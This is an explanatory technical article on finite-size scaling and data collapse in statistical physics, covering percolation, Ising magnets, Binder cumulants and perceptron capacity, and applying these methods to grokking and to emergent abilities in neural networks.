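# Finite-size scaling and data collapse for locating sudden transitions in neural network training

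## Sudden changes in training and why one curve does not locate them

Finite-size scaling is a method from statistical physics for studying abrupt changes, such as the loss of magnetism in iron as it heats up. Physicists measure the change in systems of several sizes, note where it happens and how steep it is at each size, and use the comparison to infer what an infinitely large system would do. Often they can shift and stretch the axes, by amounts that depend on size, until all the curves fall onto a single one, a result they call data collapse. Researchers have applied the method to artificial neural networks since the 1990s, and in 2025 and 2026 they used it to study the sudden gains in ability that some networks make during training.

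A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. At each training step, a program runs the network on a batch of examples, computes how wrong the outputs are, and adjusts every parameter slightly to reduce the error. A training run is the whole sequence of steps, starting from random parameters. The examples used to adjust the parameters form the training set. Researchers keep other examples out of training as a held-out set, so accuracy on them shows whether the network has learned a rule or only memorized the training answers. A learning curve plots accuracy or error against the number of steps or the amount of training data. Usually, accuracy on the two sets rises more or less together, and held-out accuracy levels off a little lower.

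### Grokking and emergent abilities

In *Grokking*, Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) trained a small transformer (the network design behind today's language models), with two layers and about 400,000 parameters, to fill in the blanks of arithmetic tables. One table held division modulo 97, in which numbers wrap round at 97 as the hours on a clock do at 12. The network received each number as a bare symbol, so the input did not indicate that 5 comes after 4. They trained the network on half of the roughly 9,300 equations and held out the rest. It got almost every training equation right in under 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the held-out equations improved very little for 100,000 steps, then climbed to nearly perfect as the run approached a million steps. Power and colleagues called this late, abrupt gain grokking.

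The delay depended heavily on how much of the table the network saw. For a table of permutations of five objects, when the training set covered 25 to 30% of the entries, removing one percentage point of data increased the median time to 99% held-out accuracy by 40 to 50%. The time needed to fit the training set barely changed. With plenty of data, the training and held-out accuracy curves were close together. For some operations, such as x³ + xy² + y modulo 97, held-out accuracy never rose substantially within the allotted steps, even with 95% of the table in the training set.

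Grokking also occurs outside the arithmetic tasks where it was first seen. Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022), in *Omnigrok*, induced it on images, language and molecules, and removed it from the arithmetic tasks. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it in linear regression and Gaussian processes, which are statistical methods that don't use neural networks.

In the same year, *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) described a different kind of sudden gain. It gathered published results in which small language models did no better than chance at a task and large ones did much better. It called an ability emergent if it was absent in smaller models but present in larger ones. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, the accuracy of the GPT-3 (OpenAI) and LaMDA (Google) model families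 stayed near zero while training compute (the total number of arithmetic operations used) grew by several orders of magnitude. Accuracy then jumped at 13 billion parameters for GPT-3 and at 68 billion for LaMDA. Wei and colleagues described this pattern as a phase transition, the physicists' term for a change such as freezing.

*Emergence* (McKenzie, 2025), a survey that runs from physics to sociology, defines an emergent property by its novelty, meaning that the whole has the property and the parts lack it. Discontinuity often accompanies novelty, but McKenzie notes that nobody has established it as either necessary or sufficient for emergence. Whether the jumps in language models are real is a separate dispute, since all-or-nothing scoring can make steady progress look sudden.

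Grokking and emergence plots also have different horizontal axes. A grokking curve follows one network over time, but each point in the plots of Wei and colleagues is a separate model, so they don't show any single network improving suddenly. Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues (2024) make another distinction in *A Percolation Model of Emergence*. Grokking happens when a network trains repeatedly on a fixed dataset and memorises it first, whereas researchers generally study emergence in networks that rarely see the same example twice, so no memorising phase precedes the gain.

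### Where is the transition?

A network's performance can improve suddenly at a particular amount of training data, model size or training step. Researchers locate the change in data by fixing the network and the length of the run, varying the size of the training set, and looking for the amount below which held-out accuracy stays poor. They locate it in model size by training networks of different sizes and comparing them at the end of training. They locate it in time by fixing everything else and recording the step at which accuracy rises sharply.

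The answers depend on one another. For the permutation table, the threshold can be defined as the smallest share of the table that gets the network to 99% within the allotted steps. If training takes 40 to 50% longer for each percentage point of data removed, a run five times as long lowers that threshold by four or five percentage points, even though the table and the network are unchanged. A data threshold therefore means little unless the number of steps is reported with it.

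Model size has the same problem. Wei and colleagues list above-chance performance on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, at 280 billion parameters for Gopher and 70 billion for Chinchilla, though the two models used about the same compute. They warn that the scale at which an ability appears is not fixed, and that better data could lower it. The model sizes tested are also far apart. On a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, the accuracy of Google's PaLM models jumped somewhere between 62 billion and 540 billion parameters. No model in between was trained, so the plot would look the same whether accuracy jumped at 300 billion or rose evenly across the gap.

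### What physicists mean by a transition

Physicists define where a transition occurs more strictly, starting from two quantities. The control parameter is what the experimenter varies. The order parameter is a measured quantity that is low on one side of the transition and high on the other. For a magnet, the control parameter is temperature and the order parameter is magnetisation, the degree to which the atoms' magnetic moments line up.

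Percolation is easier to work through by hand. Each cell of a square grid is filled at random with probability p, and some grids end up with an unbroken path of filled cells, touching along their sides, from the top edge to the bottom. The control parameter is p. The share of grids with such a path can serve as the order parameter, though Kadanoff (2010), in *Theories of Matter*, names a related quantity, the size of the connected cluster. On an infinite grid, the probability that a path exists jumps from 0 to 1 at p ≈ 0.592746. This value is the critical point, where the transition occurs in the limit of infinite size.

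No finite grid behaves like this. On a grid of two cells by two, a path exists exactly when at least one of the two columns is full. Each column is full with probability p², so the chance of a path is

R₂(p) = 1 − (1 − p²)² = 2p² − p⁴.

This curve is smooth, with no jump. It reaches one half at p = 0.5412, well below the critical point. Mertens (2021) did the same exact calculation for grids up to 24 by 24 in *Exact Percolation Probability on the Square Lattice*.

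| Cells per side | p at which half the grids have a path | Distance below the critical point |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5412 | 0.0515 |
| 3 | 0.5593 | 0.0334 |
| 10 | 0.5867 | 0.0060 |
| 24 | 0.5913 | 0.0015 |

As the grid grows, the midpoint approaches the critical point. For large grids, the distance between them shrinks in proportion to the side length to the power −7/4. Mertens used this regularity to extrapolate from small grids and estimate the critical point to about ten decimal places.

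The change also gets narrower as the grid grows. On the two-by-two grid, the chance of a path climbs from 10% to 90% between p = 0.23 and p = 0.83. On the three-by-three grid, the same climb happens between 0.31 and 0.79, according to Mertens's exact counts. Shchur's *Incipient Spanning Clusters in Square and Cubic Percolation* plots curves for a related model, which fills the links between neighbouring points rather than the cells, on grids from 10 to 200 points across. The curves get steeper on larger grids.

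On any finite grid, the chance of a path is a polynomial in p, so it has no jumps or kinks. Kadanoff makes a similar argument for magnets, whose equilibrium properties follow from a sum with one smooth exponential term for each possible arrangement of atoms. A finite sum of smooth terms is smooth, and only an infinite sum can produce a break. Strictly speaking, then, the change in any finite system is rounded, and usually displaced as well. Everyday matter contains so many particles (perhaps 10²⁰ in a cubic centimetre of air) that the rounding is too fine to see. A multiplication table with 97 symbols is far smaller, so we can't assume the rounding is negligible there.

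### What a single steep curve leaves open

Physicists distinguish transitions from smooth crossovers, which stay gradual however large the system becomes. At any one size, both produce an S-shaped curve that can be steep.

Suppose, as an invented example, that held-out accuracy follows the sigmoid 1/(1 + e^(−(f − 0.4)/w)), where f is the fraction of data in the training set, 0.4 is the centre and w is the width. A researcher measures this curve on a system of size N = 100 and finds w = 0.02. The width might be 0.02 at every size, in which case the change is a smooth crossover. It might instead follow w = 0.2/√N, which also gives 0.02 at N = 100 but shrinks to 0.002 at N = 10,000 and to zero in the infinite limit, in which case the change is a transition. Both laws predict the same curve at N = 100, so more data points or a better fit at that size cannot distinguish them. The centre is just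 as uncertain, since it might stay at 0.4 or follow 0.3 + 1/√N, which equals 0.4 at N = 100 but approaches 0.3 as N grows.

Fitting a sigmoid to one learning curve gives only that curve's midpoint and width. In *Grokking as a Falsifiable Finite-Size Transition*, Bi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) seem justified in complaining that machine-learning studies commonly declare a transition from such a fit to a single run, which physicists would consider far from sufficient.

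Even the steepness of a curve depends partly on how it is plotted. Power and colleagues plotted their division run on a logarithmic axis, where each tenfold increase in steps takes up equal space, and the rise in held-out accuracy looks abrupt and comes near the end. The rise happens between roughly 100,000 and a million steps, a range that would fill about nine tenths of the plot on a linear axis.

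Averaging over runs can have the opposite effect and make a sudden change look gradual. Each run starts from different random parameters, and if the runs jump at different times, their average rises gradually even though no single run did. Percolation is the extreme case, since any one grid either has a path or doesn't, and the curve is smooth only because it shows the fraction of many grids that have one.

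### Measuring several sizes

The remedy is to repeat the measurement at several sizes and examine how the position and width of the change depend on size. This requires varying both a control parameter, which drives the system through the change, and a size variable, which corresponds to the side length of the grid. In grokking experiments, the control parameter might be the fraction of the table in the training set, and the size variable might be the number of symbols. Plots of emergent abilities already use model size as the horizontal axis, so a single plot of that kind does not vary a second quantity.

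Comparing different sizes can show that the threshold moves in a regular way with size, that the change becomes sharper with size, or both. People often confuse these two effects. Both occur in percolation on a grid of cells, which makes it easy to assume they always occur together.

Curves from networks of different sizes can coincide after rescaling even if the transition does not sharpen as the networks grow. For example, suppose three networks reach half of their final accuracy at thresholds of 10,000, 20,000 and 40,000 training examples, and each climbs from 10% to 90% of its final accuracy between half and twice its threshold. Threshold rescaling divides the horizontal axis for each network by that network's threshold, which makes the three curves coincide exactly. This shows that the threshold doubles from each network to the next, but it is not evidence of sharpening. Relative to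 the threshold, the climb is as wide for the largest network as for the smallest, and measured in training examples, its width grows from 15,000 to 60,000.

If the largest network had made the same climb between 0.9 and 1.1 times its threshold, and the middle one between 0.75 and 1.3, dividing by the threshold would have left three curves that cross at one point and separate on either side of it. Making them coincide would also require stretching the axis around the crossing point by a factor that grows with network size. The growth of that factor measures how fast the change sharpens as networks get larger.

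## How curves from systems of different sizes are rescaled onto one

Physicists expect the stretching factor to be a power of the system's size, and they derive that power from the way fluctuations spread through a system near its critical point. Without this constraint, a researcher could pick a separate factor for each system until the curves matched.

### From the correlation length to the scaling form

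The derivation starts from the correlation length, written ξ. In a magnet, it is roughly the distance over which a fluctuation in one atom's magnetic moment still affects the others. In percolation, it is roughly the width of the larger clusters of connected cells, leaving out any cluster that spans the whole grid. Far from the critical point these clusters are a few cells wide. Closer to it they grow, and on an infinite grid their width has no upper limit:

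ξ ∝ |f − f_c|^(−ν).

Here f is the control parameter, f_c is the critical point, and ν is a critical exponent, a power that describes how a quantity changes near f_c. For percolation on a flat grid, ν is 4/3, so halving the distance to the critical point makes the clusters about 2.5 times as wide.

On a grid of side L, no cluster can be wider than L. While ξ is much smaller than L, the grid consists of many nearly independent patches, and its curve follows that of an infinite grid. The two curves separate when ξ reaches L. Setting |f − f_c|^(−ν) equal to L gives |f − f_c| = L^(−1/ν), so the rounded part of the curve has a width proportional to L^(−1/ν).

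Rescaling the whole curve requires the stronger assumption that, near the critical point, every property of the system depends on L and f only through the ratio L/ξ, apart from an overall factor. *Data collapse in the critical region using finite-size scaling with subleading corrections* (Beach, Wang and Sandvik, 2005) attributes this assumption to the physicist Michael Fisher. It holds because fluctuations near the critical point look alike at all scales much larger than the spacing between atoms. A grid of side 100 with a correlation length of 50 is then a reduced copy of a grid of side 200 with a correlation length of 100, so any change in size can be offset by a change in f.

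The ratio L/ξ is proportional to L|f − f_c|^ν. Raising it to the power 1/ν gives |f − f_c|L^(1/ν), which carries the same information and is easier to plot. Keeping the sign, so that the two sides of the transition stay apart, gives the rescaled variable x = (f − f_c)L^(1/ν). The assumption now reads

m(f, L) = L^(−a) F(x),

where m is the order parameter, and the power a and the function F are still unknown.

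The infinite system fixes a. Just past the critical point, its order parameter grows as (f − f_c)^β, where β is a second critical exponent. The formula has to reproduce this when L is very large and f stays fixed, which makes x very large. F(x) must therefore grow as x^β, and m becomes L^(−a) (f − f_c)^β L^(β/ν). An infinite system has no L, so the two powers of L must cancel, and a = β/ν. The result is the scaling form:

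m(f, L) = L^(−β/ν) F[(f − f_c) L^(1/ν)].

For a magnet, f − f_c changes sign, because order appears on cooling.

### What the exponents do to the plot

To test the form, a researcher subtracts f_c from the horizontal coordinates, which puts the critical point at zero for every curve. Multiplying the horizontal coordinates by L^(1/ν) then stretches the steep curves of large systems more than the shallow curves of small ones. Multiplying the vertical coordinates by L^(β/ν) raises the curves of the larger systems, which would otherwise lie lower at the critical point. If the form holds and the values of f_c, ν and β are right, the points from every size fall on one curve. The researcher doesn't need to know F beforehand, because the collapsed points trace it out.

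The standard test case is the Ising model, a grid of magnetic moments that each point up or down and tend to align with their neighbours. In two dimensions, its exponents are known to be exactly ν = 1 and β = 1/8. Doubling the side of the grid halves the width of the transition and lowers the magnetisation at the critical temperature by about 8%. If ν were 2, the side would have to be four times as long to halve the width. The transition sharpens more slowly with size when ν is large, so a fitted ν that keeps rising as larger systems are added suggests that the change may not be sharpening at all.

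If F is steepest at some x₀ other than zero, each measured curve is steepest at f = f_c + x₀L^(−1/ν). The distance between this point and f_c then shrinks at the same rate as the curve's width as L grows. But the distance and the width can also follow different powers of L, as they do in percolation.

Physicists care about the exponents because very different materials share the same values, a property called universality. The exponents depend on a few broad features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and not on microscopic details. Beach and colleagues simulated a quantum magnet made of two coupled layers at absolute zero and drove it through its transition by varying the coupling between the layers. They found ν = 0.715 ± 0.002, consistent with the value for an ordinary three-dimensional magnet that loses its order when heated.

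A match in one exponent is weak evidence that two systems belong to the same class, because different classes can have similar values. *Critical behavior of O(2)xO(N) symmetric models* quotes 0.630 for three-dimensional magnets whose moments point up or down and 0.672 for those whose moments rotate in a plane. An estimate with a 10% error is too imprecise to distinguish them.

### Quantities whose curves cross

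Some quantities, such as the probability R of an unbroken path across a percolation grid, need no vertical rescaling. As the grid grows, R approaches 0 below p_c and 1 above it, and multiplying by a power of L would change these limits. The scaling form therefore reduces to R(p, L) = F[(p − p_c)L^(1/ν)]. At p = p_c the bracket is zero for every L, so the curves for all sizes pass through the same height, F(0), with slopes proportional to L^(1/ν).

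The curves cross at the critical point, so it can be located before estimating any exponents. Their slopes there then give ν. If doubling L multiplies the slope by 1.5, for example, then 2^(1/ν) = 1.5 and ν is about 1.7.

The magnetisation itself does need vertical rescaling, so its curves don't cross in this way. Binder (1981), in *Finite Size Scaling Analysis of Ising Model Block Distribution Functions*, constructed a ratio from it that does not. The Binder cumulant is

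U = 1 − ⟨m⁴⟩ / (3⟨m²⟩²),

where the angle brackets stand for an average over many measurements at the same f and L. Near the critical point ⟨m⁴⟩ is proportional to L^(−4β/ν), and so is the square of ⟨m²⟩. The powers of L cancel.

On the disordered side of a magnet's transition, m scatters around zero in a bell curve, for which ⟨m⁴⟩ = 3⟨m²⟩², so U tends to 0. On the ordered side, m is close to either +M or −M, so ⟨m⁴⟩ and ⟨m²⟩² are both close to M⁴, and U tends to 2/3. The U curves for different system sizes cross in between.

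The height of the crossing is less universal than the exponents. For the three-dimensional Ising model, Binder estimated the height as 0.44 when opposite faces of the block were joined and 0.12 when they were left free. The edges matter at every block size because the correlation length at the critical point is always as large as the system. Curves for different sizes can therefore be compared only if the researcher sets up every size in the same way.

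The limits of 0 and 2/3 also require m to be positive as often as negative, but a quantity like accuracy is never negative. If nearly all runs reach 5% accuracy on one side of the change and 95% on the other, with little spread, U is close to 2/3 on both sides and dips in between. The order parameter in Bi and colleagues' grokking experiments is also positive, so they drop the two limiting values and keep the crossing test, arguing that any ratio of moments without a vertical factor must still cross at the critical point. That is correct if the scaling form holds, but in practice two curves with dips can cross more than once, and the researcher has to choose which crossings count. Bi and colleagues use what they call the dominant branch.

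The susceptibility measures how strongly the order parameter fluctuates. For a system of N elements, and leaving out a factor of temperature, it is

χ = N(⟨m²⟩ − ⟨|m|⟩²).

Away from the critical point, the system consists of many independent patches, so the variance in the bracket falls as 1/N and χ settles at a fixed value. At the critical point, the variance falls more slowly, as L^(−2β/ν). Because N = L^d in d dimensions, the peak of χ grows as L^(d − 2β/ν). Physicists write this as L^(γ/ν), where γ is the exponent with which χ diverges in an infinite system. For the two-dimensional Ising model, γ/ν is 7/4, so doubling the side length L makes the peak about 3.4 times as high.

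Bi and colleagues multiply the variance by the number of training runs, which is 50 at every size, instead of by N. They argue that this choice can't affect whether the peak grows or levels off, but it does change what growth to expect. Without the factor N, the scaling form implies that the variance at a continuous transition should fall with size as L^(−2β/ν). For a quantity confined between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, the variance can never exceed 1/4. Their order parameter is the logarithm of a ratio and has no upper limit, so its variance can grow, but not with the usual exponent γ/ν.

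### Why crossings drift

The scaling form is exact only in the limit of large L. In smaller systems a further term matters, which shrinks as L^(−ω), where ω is another positive exponent. Close to the critical point, a quantity with no vertical factor then behaves as

U(f, L) ≈ U* + A(f − f_c)L^(1/ν) + CL^(−ω),

with A and C constant and U* the crossing height for very large systems. Setting this expression equal for two systems, one of side L and one of side bL, gives the place where their curves cross:

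f − f_c = (C/A) × (1 − b^(−ω)) / (b^(1/ν) − 1) × L^(−ω − 1/ν).

Without the correction, C is zero and every pair of curves crosses exactly at f_c. With it, each pair crosses somewhere else, and the crossings drift towards f_c as the systems grow. They do so faster than the transition narrows, since the width shrinks only as L^(−1/ν). *Critical Exponents of the 3D Ising Universality Class From Finite Size Scaling* takes ω = 0.81 for the three-dimensional Ising model. With ν = 0.63, doubling both sizes divides the error of the crossing by about 5.3 and the width by about 3. (Papers differ in notation. *Phase boundary near a magnetic percolation transition* (2020) uses ω for the whole power, with 1/ν included.)

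Percolation on a square grid follows the same pattern. As the grid grows, the chance of a path at p_c tends to one half, with a correction proportional to 1/L. The distance from the midpoint to p_c therefore shrinks as L^(−1 − 3/4) = L^(−7/4), the power law Mertens used for his extrapolation, while the width shrinks only as L^(−3/4). Very small grids don't follow even the width law closely. Under that law, the width of the climb from 10% to 90% would fall from 0.60 at two cells per side to 0.44 at three, but the exact counts give 0.48 at three.

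If the crossing points drift in one direction as system size grows, an estimate of the critical point from only a few sizes can be misleading. One remedy is to track two quantities. In simulations of three-dimensional magnets, *Finite size effects on measures of critical exponents in d=3 O(N) models* reports that the crossings of the Binder cumulant and of the ratio ξ/L approach the critical point from opposite sides, so together they bracket it.

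Ignoring the correction can also give a wrong answer with a small error bar. Beach and colleagues simulated the three-dimensional Ising model on grids from 4 to 14 sites across. Fitting the plain scaling form gave a critical temperature of 4.500 ± 0.002 and ν = 0.60 ± 0.01. Adding correction terms gave 4.5114 ± 0.0002, in line with simulations of much larger grids, and ν = 0.625 ± 0.001. The first temperature is therefore off by more than five times its stated error. The corrected ν is still below the 0.630 that Calabrese and colleagues quote, by about five times its stated error, so its error bar also looks too small.

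Binder's original data show how easily shifting a parameter can hide such an error. His points for different block sizes disagreed systematically when he used the accepted critical temperature of 4.51, but scattered around a single curve when he used 4.55. He had a physical reason for the change, because the blocks were parts of a lattice only 24 sites across, which shifts the apparent transition by about 1%. Without such a reason, a better-looking collapse at a new f_c is weak evidence that the new value is correct.

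### Systems without distances

In many networks every unit can interact with every other, so there is no side length and no distance over which correlations could extend. Researchers instead use the number of elements N and write the width as N^(−1/ν). This ν differs from the one in L^(−1/ν). For a grid in d dimensions, N = L^d, so L^(−1/ν) equals N^(−1/(dν)) and the new ν is d times the old one.

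*A review of the Statistical Mechanics approach to Random Optimization Problems* (Altarelli, Monasson and colleagues, 2008) defines finite-size scaling without using a correlation length. It applies the definition to the probability that a random problem with N variables and M constraints has a solution. Near a threshold α_s in the ratio M/N, it assumes that this probability depends only on λ, where M/N = α_s(1 + λN^(−1/ν)). For the perceptron, a simple network that can be solved exactly, ν is 2.

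The exponent can sometimes be worked out without any geometry. Take a magnet in which each of N moments interacts equally with all the others, and let t be the distance from the critical temperature. Close to that temperature, the probability of a magnetisation m is proportional to

exp[−N(atm² + bm⁴)],

with a and b positive constants. At t = 0 only the fourth-power term limits m, so typical values satisfy Nm⁴ ≈ 1, or m ≈ N^(−1/4). The temperature begins to matter when Ntm² is also about 1. Substituting m ≈ N^(−1/4) gives t ≈ N^(−1/2). The width therefore shrinks as N^(−1/2), and ν = 2.

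Other systems without distances have other values of ν. When links are added at random between N points, a cluster containing a finite share of all the points appears once the average number of links per point passes a threshold. Altarelli and colleagues give the width of this transition as N^(−1/3), so ν is 3. Increasing N from a thousand to a million narrows the transition tenfold, whereas with ν = 2 it would narrow about 32-fold.

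The two-dimensional Ising model also has ν = 2 in this notation, because its old ν is 1 and d is 2. The magnet in which every spin interacts with every other has the same exponent but belongs to a different universality class. At the critical point, the order parameter falls as N^(−1/16) in the two-dimensional model and as N^(−1/4) in the magnet where all spins interact.

The value of ν also depends on which quantity the researcher uses as the size. Bi and colleagues scale their grokking curves with p, the number of symbols in the arithmetic table. If they had used p², the number of equations, the curves would collapse equally well and ν would be twice as large. An exponent from a neural network is therefore comparable with one from physics only if the two size variables correspond. Whether a training run has anything equivalent to a correlation length is a separate question.

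### Telling a transition from a crossover

The scaling form above describes a continuous transition, where the order parameter of an infinite system changes without a jump but at a singular rate. At a first-order transition, the order parameter jumps, and two states can coexist, as water and steam do at the boiling point. The correlation length stays finite there, so the derivation from L/ξ does not apply.

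A different argument gives the width. Suppose a system in equilibrium has a low state and a high state, and each of its N elements contributes equally to the advantage of one over the other. The odds of finding the system in the high state are then e^(cN(f − f_c)) for some constant c, which makes the probability

P(high) = 1 / (1 + e^(−cN(f − f_c))).

The curve climbs from 10% to 90% over a width of 4.4/(cN), which shrinks as 1/N. The curves for all sizes coincide when plotted against (f − f_c)N. Data collapse therefore also occurs at first-order transitions, with ν = 1 when ν is defined in terms of N, so collapse alone does not show that a transition is continuous.

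At f_c, half the measurements are in the low state and half are in the high one. If the order parameter is 0 in the low state and 1 in the high one, its variance is 1/4 at every size, so the susceptibility χ, which is N times the variance, is N/4. *Finite size scaling for 4-flavor QCD with finite chemical potential* (2012), a simulation of quarks, derives this proportionality to N from a distribution with two peaks. At a continuous transition, the maximum of χ grows as N raised to a power less than 1. *Phase structure of the CP(1) model* (2021), a study of a simplified quantum field theory, fits this power, finds it compatible with 1 and concludes that the transition is first-order.

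It can take a wide range of sizes to tell the two powers apart, because doubling the side of a two-dimensional grid multiplies the peak by 4 at a first-order transition and by 3.4 in the Ising model.

At a smooth crossover, the correlation length rises only to a finite maximum. Once the system is much larger than that maximum, extra elements only add independent patches, so the curve stops getting steeper and χ stops growing.

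| | Continuous transition | First-order transition | Smooth crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Width of the change | Shrinks as N^(−1/ν) | Shrinks as 1/N | Levels off above zero |
| Peak of the susceptibility | Grows as N^(γ/ν), a power below 1 | Grows in proportion to N | Levels off |
| Binder cumulant | Curves cross near f_c, at a height that settles as N grows | Curves also cross near f_c; a dip beside the crossing can fall below zero and deepen with N | No lasting common crossing |
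| Distribution of m over repeated runs at the midpoint | Broad; keeps its shape once m is multiplied by N^(β/ν) | Two separate peaks that sharpen as N grows, with fewer and fewer runs between them | One peak that narrows as N grows |

The entries describe large systems in equilibrium. Systems with built-in randomness, such as networks trained on random samples of data, can deviate from them. Each sample may have a slightly different threshold, so averaging over samples can make a first-order transition wider than 1/N.

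A negative Binder cumulant indicates a first-order transition only if the dip keeps deepening as N grows. At a single size, U can be negative because a few runs succeed while most fail, whatever the kind of change. For example, if one run in ten reaches m = 1 and the other nine stay near zero, ⟨m²⟩ and ⟨m⁴⟩ are both 0.1 and U is about −2.3.

Two peaks in the distribution are ambiguous for the same reason. Binder found them in the two-dimensional Ising model at its critical point, and in small blocks even slightly above it, though that transition is continuous. His criterion for a first-order transition was that the peaks sharpen as the system grows. He noted that near the boundary between first-order and continuous transitions, small systems can show two peaks that merge into one in larger systems.

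Trends across sizes can reverse in other ways. In *The crossover from first to second-order finite size scaling*, Borgs followed the magnetisation of one of two coexisting states as the simulated system grew. The magnetisation overshot its infinite-size value and then returned towards it, so an extrapolation from the smaller systems alone would have missed the reversal.

A smooth crossover is hardest to recognise when its maximum correlation length is large. If that maximum is 500 cells, grids 10 to 200 cells across are all smaller than the correlation length near the midpoint. Their curves steepen and their susceptibility peaks grow much as they would at a real transition, and both trends level off only on grids several times larger.

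## An exact example: how many patterns a perceptron can store

The perceptron, a model of a single neuron, is a simple neural network whose whole transition curve follows from an exact formula at every size. It has N inputs and one adjustable weight for each. It multiplies each input by its weight, adds the results, and outputs +1 if the sum is positive and −1 if it is negative.

The task is to memorise random labels. Each pattern is a list of N random numbers, with a label of +1 or −1 chosen by coin toss. A perceptron can store P patterns if one choice of weights produces all P labels. The control parameter is α = P/N, the number of patterns per weight, and the size variable is N. The order parameter is the fraction of the 2^P possible labelings that a perceptron can produce, which is close to 1 when α is small and close to 0 when α is large.

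### Cover's count

With two inputs, a drawing is enough to find the fraction. Each pattern is a point in the plane, and the weights fix a straight line through the origin, with +1 on one side and −1 on the other. As the line turns through a full circle, it passes over each of the P points twice, and one label changes each time, so it produces 2P labelings. That is 6 of the 8 possible labelings for three patterns, 8 of 16 for four, and 10 of 32 for five.

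Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, gave the count for any number of inputs and credited earlier proofs going back to the geometer Schläfli. The count requires that no N of the patterns be linearly dependent, a condition that patterns drawn from a bell curve meet with probability one. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, derives it by adding one pattern at a time. Let C(P, N) be the number of labelings of P patterns that N weights can produce. When a new pattern arrives, each of these labelings extends to at least one labeling of P + 1 patterns. It extends to two if the boundary can pass exactly through the new point, because a tiny nudge then puts the point on either side. Forcing the boundary through a given point uses up one degree of freedom, so C(P, N − 1) of the labelings allow it. Therefore

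C(P + 1, N) = C(P, N) + C(P, N − 1).

Dividing both sides by 2^(P + 1) turns the counts into fractions. The fraction for P + 1 patterns and N weights is the average of the fractions for P patterns with N weights and with N − 1 weights. A coin-tossing game that starts with N weights follows the same rule. Each pattern after the first adds a fair toss, heads removes one weight, and at least one weight must remain at the end. The fraction of labelings that a perceptron can produce is therefore the probability that P − 1 fair tosses give at most N − 1 heads.

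When P = 2N, there are 2N − 1 tosses. This number is odd, so either heads or tails must come up more often, and tails come up more often when there are at most N − 1 heads. Both outcomes are equally likely, so the fraction is exactly one half at α = 2 for every N.

### The collapse

P − 1 tosses give (P − 1)/2 heads on average, with a standard deviation of √(P − 1)/2. For large P the number of heads follows a bell curve, and the fraction is approximately

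Φ((2N − P)/√(P − 1)),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. Now put P = αN. The numerator becomes −(α − 2)N, and for α near 2 the denominator is close to √(2N). The fraction therefore tends to

Φ(−x/√2), with x = (α − 2)√N.

This is the scaling form with α_c = 2, ν = 2 and no vertical factor. Exact values from the coin-toss formula show how accurate it is at modest sizes.

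| N | Fraction at α = 2.2 | α at which x = 1 | Fraction at x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.248 | 2.2 | 0.248 |
| 100 | 0.088 | 2.1 | 0.245 |
| 400 | 0.0035 | 2.05 | 0.242 |
| Infinite | 0 | 2 | 0.240 |

Between N = 25 and N = 400, the fraction falls by a factor of about 70 at fixed α but hardly changes at fixed x. Its small difference from the limit at fixed x roughly halves each time N quadruples, so this correction shrinks as 1/√N. At α = 2 the correction is zero, so the crossing point doesn't drift.

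The threshold is 2N patterns, so plotting against α instead of P is already a kind of threshold rescaling. The factor √N measures the sharpening. The drop from 90% to 10% takes about 3.6√N patterns, so it widens from 18 patterns at N = 25 to 72 at N = 400, but in patterns per weight it narrows from 0.72 to 0.18.

Cover's report also gives a more intuitive account. Suppose a perceptron with N weights receives random patterns one at a time until no choice of weights can fit them all. The number it stores has the same distribution as the number of fair coin tosses needed to get N heads, which has a mean of 2N and a standard deviation of √(2N). A perceptron with 10,000 weights can therefore store about 20,000 patterns, give or take 141. The standard deviation grows as √N and the mean grows as N, so the relative width of the transition falls as 1/√N.

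Cover also gave the bell-curve limit in 1964, and the collapse follows from it. In *Finite size scaling in neural networks* (1997), Nadler and Fink recognised the collapse as finite-size scaling and used it to study networks for which no exact formula exists.

The value 2 depends on the patterns and labels being random. The review *Computational models of learning and synaptic plasticity* (2024) reports that the capacity is higher for correlated patterns, though still proportional to N. In *Computational Capacity of an Odorant Discriminator*, a perceptron must separate whole curves, each traced by one odour as its concentration varies. The critical point is also above 2, and the curves for different N cross at a height below one half. *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* (2019) extends Cover's method to groups of points that must share a label. For one arrangement of three-point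 groups, the capacity is about 0.46 groups per weight.

### Shift and rounding

A few years after Nadler and Fink, Korutcheva and Tonchev, in *Finite Size Scaling of Perceptron*, separately measured how far the steepest point of each curve lies from α = 2 (the shift) and how wide the steep region is (the rounding). For N between 100 and 400, the shift shrank as N to the power −1.001, which they took to be 1/N. The rounding shrinks more slowly, as 1/√N.

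The coin tosses explain the difference. The exact fraction falls fastest around P = 2N − 1, one pattern short of 2N at every size, while the width of the drop is proportional to √N patterns. In the scaling form, Φ(−x/√2) is steepest at x = 0, so the steepest point has no shift of order 1/√N, only a smaller one. The exponents for the shift and the width therefore differ, as they do in percolation, and a researcher who estimated ν only from the movement of the steepest point would get 1 instead of 2.

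Korutcheva and Tonchev also call the transition first-order, because the fraction jumps from 1 to 0 in the infinite-size limit. But in percolation, the probability of an unbroken path jumps in the same way at a continuous transition, so such a jump doesn't show that a transition is first-order. They acknowledge that the perceptron lacks the coexisting phases of an ordinary first-order transition.

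### Binary weights

Cover's argument relies on moving the boundary slightly, which is impossible if every weight must be +1 or −1. There are then only 2^N weight settings. Each reproduces a given random labeling with probability 2^(−P), so the expected number of solutions is 2^(N − P), and solutions almost never exist once α exceeds 1. This gives an upper limit on the critical point but not its value.

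Nadler and Fink estimated the value by brute force. For networks of up to 30 inputs, they checked every setting of the weights, about a billion at the largest size, against roughly a thousand random sets of patterns and labels per data point. They also studied networks with a hidden layer, in which the inputs are divided among K perceptrons. The output is the majority vote of the K perceptrons in a committee machine, and the product of their signs in a parity machine.

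| Network | K | α_c | ν | Fraction stored at α_c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single perceptron | 1 | 0.796 ± 0.010 | 1.68 ± 0.09 | 0.70 |
| Committee machine | 3 | 0.899 ± 0.008 | 1.28 ± 0.06 | 0.49 |
| Committee machine | 5 | 0.932 ± 0.012 | 1.15 ± 0.08 | 0.36 |
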